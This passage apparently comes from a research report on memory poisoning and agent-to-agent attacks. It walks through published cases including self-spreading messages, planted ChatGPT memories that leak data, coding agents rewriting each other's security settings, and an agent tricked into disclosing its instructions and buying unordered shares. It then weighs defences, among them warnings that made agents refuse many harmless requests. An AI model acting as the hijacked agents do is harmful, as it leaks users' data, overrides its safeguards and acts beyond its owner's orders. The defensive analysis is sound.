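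The documents lend some support to the assumption that assistants can be reinfected. In one run, a document written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. If an owner cleaned an assistant's memory but left such a document in circulation, the assistant could become infected again. The researchers didn't test this, since nobody cleaned any assistants during the runs.

An off-the-shelf classifier, tested as a check on what enters memory, flagged all 104 infected sets of memories and none of 104 harmless ones. It also flagged all 24 sets that contained legitimate instructions, such as an owner's request to confirm the total before ordering. When asked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, the classifier flagged only 4 of those 24 and still caught every infected set from the main attack. It usually missed a false belief stored without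 any instruction, although such a belief wouldn't spread by itself.

### One agent, many users

If several people share an agent, an attacker can reach all of them without infecting a second agent. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, studied agents that serve groups in workplaces and chat channels. The attacker, an ordinary member of the group, states a rule that sounds like a helpful policy, such as including a particular link in every reminder. The agent later applies the rule to reminders for everyone else.

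This attack differs from the usual prompt injection because the instruction comes from a user, so a defence that separates user instructions from outside data doesn't stop it. With Claude Sonnet 4, standard prompt injections succeeded in 0–1% of tests in simulated office and Slack tasks, while the attack through another user succeeded in 77% of the office tests and 98% of the Slack tests. Averaged over those settings and an airline booking system, it succeeded in 85% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% with GPT-4.1. A filter for suspicious messages lowered these figures to 56% and 43%. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, was the least affected at 19%. All of the models are now old.

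Patlan and colleagues also ran five tasks for different groups of users at once. In most of the sessions where the attack worked at all, it affected at least four of the five tasks, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages. Their explanation is that models distinguish the user from the system but don't reliably distinguish one user from another.

As a defence, they had a small model sort users into groups by task and showed the agent only the current group's messages. No attack then crossed from one group to another, though an attacker in the same group as the victim could still succeed. The agent completed fewer of its Slack tasks (67% instead of 81%), apparently because the sorting sometimes hid information it needed, but its performance on the other tasks changed little.

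### Where the chains break

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that self-spreading messages are a real but currently limited risk. In the main test, two agents met briefly and exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files. Newly infected agents then met fresh ones. An automated search produced messages that got agents to do something harmful or annoying, such as deleting a user's files, and to pass the message on. These messages spread steadily among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

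Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put the message into its SOUL.md file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Self-repair of this kind never happened in *AgentWorm*'s restart tests, so whether an infection lasts probably depends a good deal on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone doesn't predict resistance.

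The message also spread more often when agents stored it in SOUL.md, which is loaded into every session. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that stored it in another file succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. Agents with other work to do also spread it less, often because their tasks distracted them.

Messages that promoted an ideology tended to change as agents passed them on. One message in favour of American dominance became a message about the computer systems the agents ran on. It kept spreading but no longer served its original purpose. The more durable messages included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

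In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all infections, even after the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. This near-complete protection conflicts with *AgentWorm*, where the most specific warning still left a 37% attack success rate. The models, attacks and warnings all differed, and nobody has tried both warnings against the same worm. The *Mind Viruses* warning may have worked better because it described self-spreading messages themselves, whereas the one in *AgentWorm* mainly listed files and sources.

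Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook, where agents had to spread the message through public posts. The same search found no message that spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and infected agents reposted only weakened versions. The researchers got moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus, a script that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md as soon as the agent ran it.

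## Has any of this happened outside the laboratory?

Companies have tried to plant advertising in assistants' memories, and accounts on Moltbook have posted instructions meant to make other agents hand over cryptocurrency, but neither case has a confirmed victim. Researchers have also found ways to attack ChatGPT, ServiceNow and several coding agents, but they staged those attacks themselves. News reports sometimes confuse these staged attacks with real attempts, or treat an invented scenario as something that happened.

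### Companies that wanted to be remembered

The best-documented attempts to poison memory come from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. The companies usually put the link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained paragraphs of sales copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software supplies the code for the buttons, so adding one takes little skill.

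As in *MURMUR*, the instruction reaches the assistant as a user's own message, so a provenance record might attribute it to the owner.

There is good evidence that companies are trying this, but none on how much it achieves. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. The report's most alarming story, about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended, is explicitly hypothetical.

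OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, overstates the number of companies. It gives a figure of over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is the most obvious place to look for agents attacking agents. According to the security company Zenity, an OpenClaw agent connected to the site fetches new posts every 30 minutes by default and processes them without human review. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes one account that tried to exploit this. The account posted as an agent claiming that its human abused it and offering to share the human's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents that looked through the account's other posts would find hidden instructions to create a skill that transfers cryptocurrency without asking for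 confirmation. Several agents recognised the trap and warned others in the comments.

This was a real attempt, but Zenity Labs did not verify that any agent created the skill or lost money. It also could not tell whether an agent or a human had devised the posts.

Several groups have counted hostile posts. *Moltbook Risk Assessment* flagged 506 posts containing prompt injections, or 2.6% of its sample. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the same figure for Moltbook's first 72 hours. It adds that some injections could push agents into upvoting posts or following accounts, which is much less serious than theft. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts from 17 days. *No Agent's Land*, which presents the same study, describes most of the content as benign.

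*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,485 posts from nine days. Social engineering made up 31.9% of the attacks and prompt injection 3.7%. The paper says on this basis that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but the percentages measure how common each type of attack was, not how often it worked. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones, though some of that engagement may have been warnings like the ones Zenity Labs saw.

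A researcher from the security company Tenable joined the site posing as a bot. The researcher considered prompt injection a real risk but saw no sign that bots were being compromised in bulk, and found it hard to tell real bots from fake ones and from humans. Zenity Labs points out that an exposed database had also let anyone take control of agents on the site. A hostile post might therefore come from an agent, a person pretending to be one, or a person using somebody else's agent.

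### Planted memories in commercial products

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a lasting attack on ChatGPT's memory, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Having ChatGPT read a hostile web page or document was enough to plant an instruction in its memory. In every later conversation on the Mac app, the instruction made ChatGPT load an invisible image from the attacker's server, using a web address that contained what the user had typed.

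In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a full demonstration of the data theft in June. In September, OpenAI stopped the data from leaking, but a web page could still plant a memory.

A year later, Zvika Babo found another way to get data out of ChatGPT, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. By then OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses and from opening an attacker's addresses stored in its memory. OpenAI had also tried to keep memory apart from connected services such as Gmail. ChatGPT couldn't use its memory after using such a service, but it could still use its memory first and then the service.

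Babo's attack began when the user shared a file with ChatGPT that planted two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow it before answering any message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The email contained a web address for each letter and digit, so ChatGPT could spell out stolen data by opening the addresses in order, without altering any of them. As with Ash's constitution, the memory only pointed to the attacker's orders, which were in the email.

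In another version, ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same attack to each address. Because the server sent the emails, the agent did not copy the message to other agents by itself. Radware reports a 100% success rate for one variation but does not give the number of attempts.

OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Babo's first report. Pulipaka and colleagues still got ChatGPT to store planted memories in 2026.

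Businesses that build their own agents face a similar problem. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for creating agents. A user gave the chatbot a link to a hostile page. When the session ended, a model summarized it, and text on the page caused the model to include the attacker's instructions in the summary. Bedrock then added the summary to the system instructions for later sessions. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the chatbot booked it normally and silently sent the details to the attacker.

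Unit 42 ran this demonstration with Bedrock's guardrails switched off. The demonstration shows how the attack works on a minimally protected chatbot, but not how many businesses run chatbots with so little protection.

### Products in which one agent can turn another

Rehberger also found that coding agents could attack each other through their settings. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, hostile text takes over GitHub Copilot and makes it edit the configuration of Claude Code, which the developer uses on the same project. When the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in turn. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, points out that agents had by then become less able to change their own settings, but that a second agent could change them instead.

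The attack still worked in March 2026 with a different pair of agents. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex generally refused to weaken their own security settings but would weaken each other's. They recognised the attack when one file contained the instructions for both agents, but complied when Kaplan separated the instructions so that each agent saw only the part about the other. Codex's sandbox did not prevent this because it protected Codex's own settings but treated Claude Code's as ordinary project files.

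This combines memory poisoning with inter-agent exploitation in ordinary commercial software. Neither agent has to trust the other, or even exchange a message with it. But Kaplan gives no success rate, and the attacker must first get hostile instructions into files that the agents read. In September 2026, Vaughan (2026) gave a second-hand account of research on a related problem, in which text from a single tool result ends up in a project's shared memory and every later agent on the project loads it as configuration.

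ServiceNow sells software for handling workplace requests, and the agents in that software communicate with each other. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni hid an instruction in a support ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into Costello's. In other tests, agents gave administrator rights to a malicious user.

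The agents could do this because they acted with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. By default, the software also grouped agents in the same channel into one team and let them find each other. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

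Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack through an ordinary chat window. The researchers asked the supervising agent of a sample energy-management system what its helpers could do, identified the agents behind it, and had it pass an order, unaltered, to one of them, which then created a fraudulent refund ticket. The system was a teaching example, so no money was at stake. In separate work on AgentCore, another Amazon service, Unit 42 warns that permissions created automatically during set-up could let an attacker reach the memory of other agents.

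Unit 42 uses the term agent session smuggling for an attack in which one agent manipulates another. A financial assistant asked an outside research agent for market news. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the assistant disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another run, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. The agents communicated through Agent2Agent, an open standard for agents from different organisations. The standard worked as designed, and the attacks succeeded because the assistant trusted the research agent.

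| Case | What the attacker needed | Vendor's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, ChatGPT memory | A page or document that the user had ChatGPT read | Initially closed the report on false memories | Leak fixed in September 2024, planting not fixed |
| Radware, ChatGPT memory | A file that the user shared, plus an email | Accepted the report | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Rehberger, Copilot and Claude Code | Hostile text that Copilot would read | Microsoft judged it not severe enough for immediate action | No fix reported |
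| Kaplan, Claude Code and Codex | Instructions in project files | None reported for the attack across agents | Still worked in March 2026 |
| AppOmni, ServiceNow | An account that could create tickets | Called the behaviour intended | Clearer documentation only |
| Unit 42, Bedrock memory | A link that the user gave to the chatbot | Amazon pointed to its guardrails | No platform flaw, optional protection |
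| Unit 42, Bedrock agent teams | Ordinary access to the chat | Amazon pointed to its guardrails | Guardrail stopped the attacks |
| Unit 42, agent sessions | A hostile agent that the victim's agent contacted | None reported | No flaw in the standard |

OpenAI fixed the leaks from ChatGPT, but the other vendors mostly treated the problem as a configuration issue. They have a point, since customers buy these products so that agents can cooperate, and administrators can require approval for risky actions. But ServiceNow's risky settings were the defaults, and AppOmni found that agents often ended up in the same team without users realising it. The companies that found these problems also have an interest in making them look large, since AppOmni, Radware and Palo Alto Networks all sell products they present as protection against such attacks.

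### Demonstrations that turned into incidents

The security company Forcepoint published Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* in July 2026 or soon after. The article describes an assistant that reads a hidden note on a web page and, a month later, sends a stranded traveller to a fake booking service called ABC Travel Support. ABC Travel Support is fictional. The "agent" in the article's simulation is a short script that searches for set phrases and contains no language model, so the simulation can't show that a real agent would store or use the note.

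In August, the headline of TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presented Forcepoint's example as something experts had found, although the article itself calls it a scenario. Measured attacks on real models show that agents can be tricked this way, but the Forcepoint story adds no evidence of it. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) again introduced the threat through Forcepoint's warning rather than an actual victim.

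Other accounts present researchers' demonstrations as criminal attacks. Aviatrix, a security company, describes session smuggling as an "incident" from early 2024 that let malicious actors hijack agents' sessions, but Unit 42 says it has not observed the attack in the wild. *The new ChatGPT macOS Flaw (SpAIware)* (Divinsky, 2024) introduces Rehberger's demonstration as an exploit by "threat actors".

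### Would anyone notice a real attack?

None of these accounts describes a confirmed criminal attack in which someone used one agent to exploit another. The attempted theft on Moltbook comes closest, but nobody has shown that it worked. Such an attack would be hard to detect, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it sounds.

The user normally sees only the agent's final answer. In Unit 42's demonstration, the smuggled questions and the share purchase appeared in a developer's view that ordinary customers wouldn't have. At ServiceNow, the agents used an administrator's privileges, so the theft could easily look like the administrator's own work in a log. A planted memory is harder to trace to its source because of the delay before it takes effect. Searches for known attacks are also more likely to find clumsy ones. Microsoft advises security teams to look for links whose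 prompts contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which a more careful attacker could avoid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice one attack in five, investigators trace one in five of those to another agent, and one in five of the traced cases becomes public. The expected number of public cases from 100 attacks would be

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

If the attacks were independent, there would be a 45% chance of no public case. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore evidence against very widespread attacks, but it is only weak evidence about whether there have been a few dozen.

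Criminals may also have had little reason to deceive agents. A malicious skill reached the front page of ClawHub in early 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), tricked casual users into pasting a command that downloaded scripts for stealing data or cryptocurrency. The attack didn't need to deceive an agent, because the users ran the command themselves.

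## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defender can interrupt these attacks when a message arrives, when the agent saves something, or when it loads and acts on what it saved. Failing that, they can find and remove the planted memory afterwards. Several defences work well against ready-made attacks, but few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. The drawbacks range from almost none to making the agent refuse most unusual requests.

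### When a message arrives

OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for ranking the security weaknesses of web applications, published a list of ten critical risks for AI agents in December 2025. One entry covers memory and context poisoning and another covers insecure communication between agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that both had already happened. They cited an attack on Gemini's memory as an example of the first but gave none of the second.

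Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains the entries more fully in his slides, *Agentic Security*. He describes communication between agents as insecure when they don't check who sent a message or whether someone has altered it, which lets an attacker forge messages, change them or resend old ones. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents start sending it privileged instructions. He recommends that agents sign their messages and prove their identity to each other. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any change to the message makes the check fail. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* adds that the system should separately determine what each agent may do.

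An identity check would have stopped the false Chris in the February study, who only changed a display name. It doesn't protect against a genuine agent that someone has misled. The emails Flux received from Ash were authentic, and the three false auditors on Microsoft's platform could have signed every message from their own accounts. Sotiropoulos also advises developers not to trust instructions from other agents, and this advice matters more for the attacks in the published experiments.

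Agents can also confirm a request through a channel that its sender doesn't control. Doug and Mira did not do this when they asked Andy's supposedly stolen account whether it was stolen. Ben's agent could check by asking Ben or looking up the accountant in the company's own records. No published study appears to have measured how many attacks such checks would stop.

### The price of suspicion

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers make agents warier of messages in general. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a technician that controlled a robot. They gave the manager an ordinary research task and, after the agents had processed two messages, sent a malicious one to a randomly chosen agent other than the manager or the technician. The message was meant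 to make the team mix chemicals that would explode, and a run counted as a failure if an agent ordered the robot to mix them.

Two of the defences were warnings in the system prompt. The passive warning told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two defences, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines, gave each agent a false first memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it. In the active vaccine, the agent also remembered warning the others. The remembered request was unrelated to explosions, and in one vaccine it was to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

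The researchers ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. To measure whether the defences made agents less cooperative, they gave the agents harmless but odd requests and counted how many the agents followed, with 180 trials for each combination of model and defence.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
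| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety results are too close to rank the defences. The active vaccine prevented an explosion in 162 of 180 runs and the active warning in 158. Their side effects differ much more, because warnings made agents refuse many harmless requests and vaccines didn't. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion under the active warning, but it followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, the warning reduced the share of safe runs from 86.1% to 66.7%.

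Whether a warning is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. The passive warning prevented about 10.5 more explosions per 100 attacks and led agents to refuse about 34.8 more of every 100 harmless requests. If a share a of unusual requests are attacks, the warning pays for itself when

harm of one attack ÷ cost of one refusal > (34.8 ÷ 10.5) × (1 − a) ÷ a

If one request in 100 is an attack, the defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 330 times as much harm as a refusal. An explosion easily meets that threshold, but a leaked meeting agenda might not. The calculation is rough because the two rates come from different tests.

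The vaccines seem to avoid this trade-off, at least here. Like the false success records in *MemoryGraft*, they give the model an example to imitate. But the agents always had the false memory in their context. An agent that searches a large memory store might not retrieve it when it's needed, and an agent with a sliding window would eventually drop it.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks, in one setting, and that following odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation. The models they used are now very old. On Microsoft's platform, some agents became more guarded after reading other agents' warnings, but an owner can't rely on this.

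### When the agent saves something

For memory poisoning, Sotiropoulos recommends isolating memory, encrypting it and checking content before storage. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the store, but it would not have stopped most of the attacks on memory, because the agent wrote the hostile entry itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, advises developers to quarantine suspicious entries for human review. AWS also warns against checking only what arrives through the public interface, because messages between agents and automatic summaries then enter memory unchecked.

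Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how much such checks catch. They wrote 1,227 attacks of three kinds and ran them on ten models:

- **Direct.** One record contains a false claim, such as a notice that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- **Split.** Several records look harmless separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together.
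- **Dormant.** A record has no effect until a particular task comes up. One example adds an outside recipient to the month-end financial report.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's answer, and the share of correct answers when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
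| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check, filter and ranking combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results on split and dormant attacks to a structural limit of checking records when they are saved. The check covers one record at a time, before anyone knows which other records or which task that record will be used with. A check that admits every plausible-looking record lets these attacks through, while a stricter one also rejects ordinary notes.

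The explanation is sound, but the numbers support it less strongly than the paper's wording suggests. The language-model judge prevented about three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks in both the direct and the dormant group. More dormant attacks got through mainly because more of them worked without the judge. Some of the examples also contain suspicious details. The last piece of the split attack includes the attacker's address, and the dormant record names an outsider who should receive company finances. Gao and colleagues fixed their cases in advance and did not adapt them to any one filter, so an attacker who hid these details better might succeed more often than the table shows.

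Combining defences helped, but less than one might hope. If the three combined methods had failed independently on split attacks, the share that succeeded would have been

51.7% × (22.5 ÷ 51.7) × (20.4 ÷ 51.7) × (17.0 ÷ 51.7) ≈ 3%

The actual figure was 11.6%, so the same attacks seem to have got past several defences at once.

Most of the methods reduced accuracy only slightly. The exception was a standard filter that rejects text a language model rates as improbable. It reduced the share of correct answers to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed. Hostile text corrupted behaviour more often when it entered memory from another agent or a tool than when a user typed it, which is a good reason to check the routes into memory that AWS says developers forget.

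### Scoring a memory before admitting it

Changing the tone of an attack can be enough to get it past a filter. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to assistants that already held memories of a simulated working week. Some versions of their attack, GhostWriter, gave orders, while others stated false facts or made polite requests. A detector built on a GPT model flagged 85% of the orders but only 6% of the other versions. Another detector, trained specifically to find prompt injections, flagged neither kind.

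Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, undefended assistants stored about 98% of the polite attacks. They acted on about 60%, apparently counting only the attacks they later retrieved.

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, combines a policy for saving memories with a screen for retrieving them. The loosest version of the policy only asks a model whether a memory will be useful. The middle version has the model score four qualities from 0 to 1, and ordinary software then calculates

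usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1 for type, a workflow 0.7, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. The owner's own statements score 1 for origin, an untrusted email 0.2 and an unknown source 0. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the software rejects it.

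The false bank account in the notes of Ben's agent would pass. It counts as a fact, so its risk is zero no matter who supplied it. If the model rates it essential for future payments but completely untrustworthy, its usefulness is still 0.6. A workflow from an untrusted email also passes, with a risk of 0.56. So it isn't surprising that this version did poorly. With GPT-5.4-mini, even the best-protected assistant stored 71% of the polite attacks.

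The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist, including the entry's source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A bad score on behaviour change alone is enough to reject the entry. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text has misled the first. With three of the four models, this version cut the share of attacks stored to 15% on average. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, the share was still 77% because the model struggled with the checklist.

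### Taking the decision away from the agent

Rules about who may change which file don't require anyone to judge the content. The sandbox that stopped *AgentWorm* is the extreme case, because it discards even useful changes to the agent's instructions. Read-only instruction files are less restrictive because the agent can still keep ordinary notes elsewhere, but those notes can contain a false claim or a malicious link.

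Requiring the owner's approval allows more flexibility, provided the owner understands what they are approving. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, an attack that researchers at Cisco found in Claude Code. A developer copies a software project, the agent notices that some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The installation seems routine, but without the developer's knowledge it also changes the agent's memory and the settings that run with every interaction. Anthropic responded by taking user memories out of the system prompt, so a planted entry no longer has the system prompt's authority. OWASP's author, who worked on the Cisco research, calls this the right fix for that route.

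Provenance labels are useful only if something acts on them. In Gao and colleagues' test, ranking unreliable sources lower cut split attacks by two-thirds but barely affected direct and dormant ones. This is probably because a split attack fails if the search drops any of its pieces, while a single hostile record can rank lower and still be retrieved. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends using provenance more strictly, so that the software saves nothing until it has established where the content came from and whether the user wanted it saved. The company says Microsoft 365 Copilot filters out hostile text before writing a memory and checks each explicit save against the user's apparent intention, but it gives no success rates.

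### When the agent loads and uses a memory

AM-Sentry's screen has a model check memories again and reject unsuitable ones, this time with the user's request as context. It drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also drops instructions unless they come from a trusted source. When the screen was combined with the strictest saving policy, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three models and 20% of the time with Llama.

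This is a large improvement on the 60% without a defence, though the two figures may not have the same denominator. The measured drop in answer quality was small. On one of the memory systems, the similarity between the assistants' answers and the correct ones usually fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test covered only five simulated days, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. They also tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Using a politer tone worked well against the other detectors, so an attacker who could practise against the checklist would probably do better than 12%.

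A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares memories with each other. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it has the model work out what it would do based on each retrieved memory, then looks for a memory that leads to a different action from the others. If an agent retrieves five records of earlier software releases, and four lead it to run the tests first while one leads it to skip them, A-MemGuard flags the exception and stores it as a lesson about what to avoid. It could also flag a legitimate new procedure the first time it appears.

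*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15%. This summary warrants some caution because it names the wrong authors for A-MemGuard and describes it as checking memories before they are saved, when it actually checks them at retrieval.

Comparing memories works only while most of them are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. If the software retrieves five records, three forged ones are enough to make the genuine ones look wrong. In most of the *AgentPoison* tests, the agents retrieved only planted records, so a comparison would have found no disagreement. *MemForm* (2026) points out that the check is undefined for a single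 record, and Torres and colleagues add that it doesn't suit stores of plain facts, which have no reasoning to compare.

Permission checks on actions don't depend on identifying which memory is false. A rule that Ben must confirm any payment to a new account would catch the false account number even if it had got past every filter. The drawback is that these checks interrupt the owner. Zha and Wang's defence, which takes away an agent's risky powers after it reads outside text, has a similar drawback.

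An attacker can also target the person who approves an agent's actions. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that, because of a poisoned memory, tells a finance employee that a payment is safe because it has verified the company's policy. The employee then approves a fraudulent payment. A screen showing the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the payment records, would protect Ben better than his agent's explanation. Permission checks can't do much about an agent that recommends the attacker's product, because it is allowed to recommend products.

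### Finding and removing a planted memory

An investigator who looks at one session at a time is likely to miss the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* explains that planting the memory looks like a normal save in one session, and using it looks like a normal read in another. The logs have to connect the two sessions. Microsoft records each change to Copilot's memory in a log that a company's security staff can search, and it describes the goal as a complete trail from the original source to the memory to its later effects.

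Removing planted records usually corrects an agent's answer. When Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent had retrieved and repeated the request, the misled answers became correct in 95.7% of direct cases, 88.9% of split cases and 92.2% of dormant cases. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers knew which records to remove.

They also measured how far the pieces of a split attack depend on each other:

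interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

The interaction between two pieces of an attack is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, minus the effect of removing both. If the attack needs both pieces, removing either one stops it completely, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each piece does half the damage by itself, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The measured interaction averaged 0.176, in tests where removing the whole set reduced the match with the attacker's answer by 0.478, so the pieces depended on one another to some extent. An investigator who finds and removes only one piece may already prevent much of the damage, though it would be unwise to stop there.

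Copies are harder to deal with. Suppose Ben's agent has used the false account number in a summary of the supplier and then used the summary in a payment checklist. Deleting the original note changes neither. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this with software that signs every entry, keeps a log that exposes tampering, and records which retrieved entries influenced each new one. Each link has a weight, and an entry becomes untrusted if an untrusted entry strongly influenced it. The note would make the summary untrusted, and the summary would make the checklist untrusted. Ouyang and Hou use the record mainly to stop untrusted material from justifying sensitive actions, but an owner could follow the same links to find what needs deleting.

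In tests, the full system reduced the success of three memory attacks to zero and added less than a millisecond per operation. The tests used a deterministic harness designed to isolate the mechanism, so they show that the rules work as intended but are weaker evidence of how well a language model would judge influence in ordinary use. The guarantee covers only links above a set threshold, and an attacker who knew this could try to spread the influence thinly over many entries to stay below it.

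Restoring an old copy of the memory is simpler. Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from OWASP, checks every read and write and keeps fingerprints of fields that should never change. According to the security company Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, it can also return the memory to a known good state. But Ben would lose three weeks of useful notes along with the false one, and he would have to know when the corruption began. Restoring his agent's memory also wouldn't clean a shared document or another agent that had picked up the same content.

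### Better models or limits outside them?

Some evidence suggests that developers could solve much of the problem by training models better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the self-spreading messages in *Mind Viruses*, and only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the public contest that OpenClaw's developers cite. A model that recognises hostile text doesn't need its owner to approve every command, and it can respond to situations that no rule covers.

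Microsoft takes the opposite view on access to memory. It wants ordinary, predictable software to enforce the boundaries and writes that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." One reason is that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A software rule that blocks payments to new accounts will stop every such payment, however many times the attacker tries, provided the rule has no gaps.

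The disagreement also depends on which attacks people have in mind. Better training could plausibly teach a model to ignore an instruction that comes from a web page, but not to spot a false account number that nothing in the context contradicts. In Gao and colleagues' tests without defences, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 66.9% of the time, more than any of the other nine models, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B did so 61.4% of the time. Greater ability didn't help in these tests, perhaps because using what is in memory is part of being a capable assistant.

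Limits outside the model also have a weakness, since someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and that list won't include a slanted summary or a poor recommendation. Many outside defences also contain a model. AM-Sentry's strictest policy worked much better with the more capable judge models than with Llama, so better training would improve it too. No published study appears to have compared a stronger model without outside limits to a weaker one with them, using the same attacks.

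### Which controls would have stopped the constitution?

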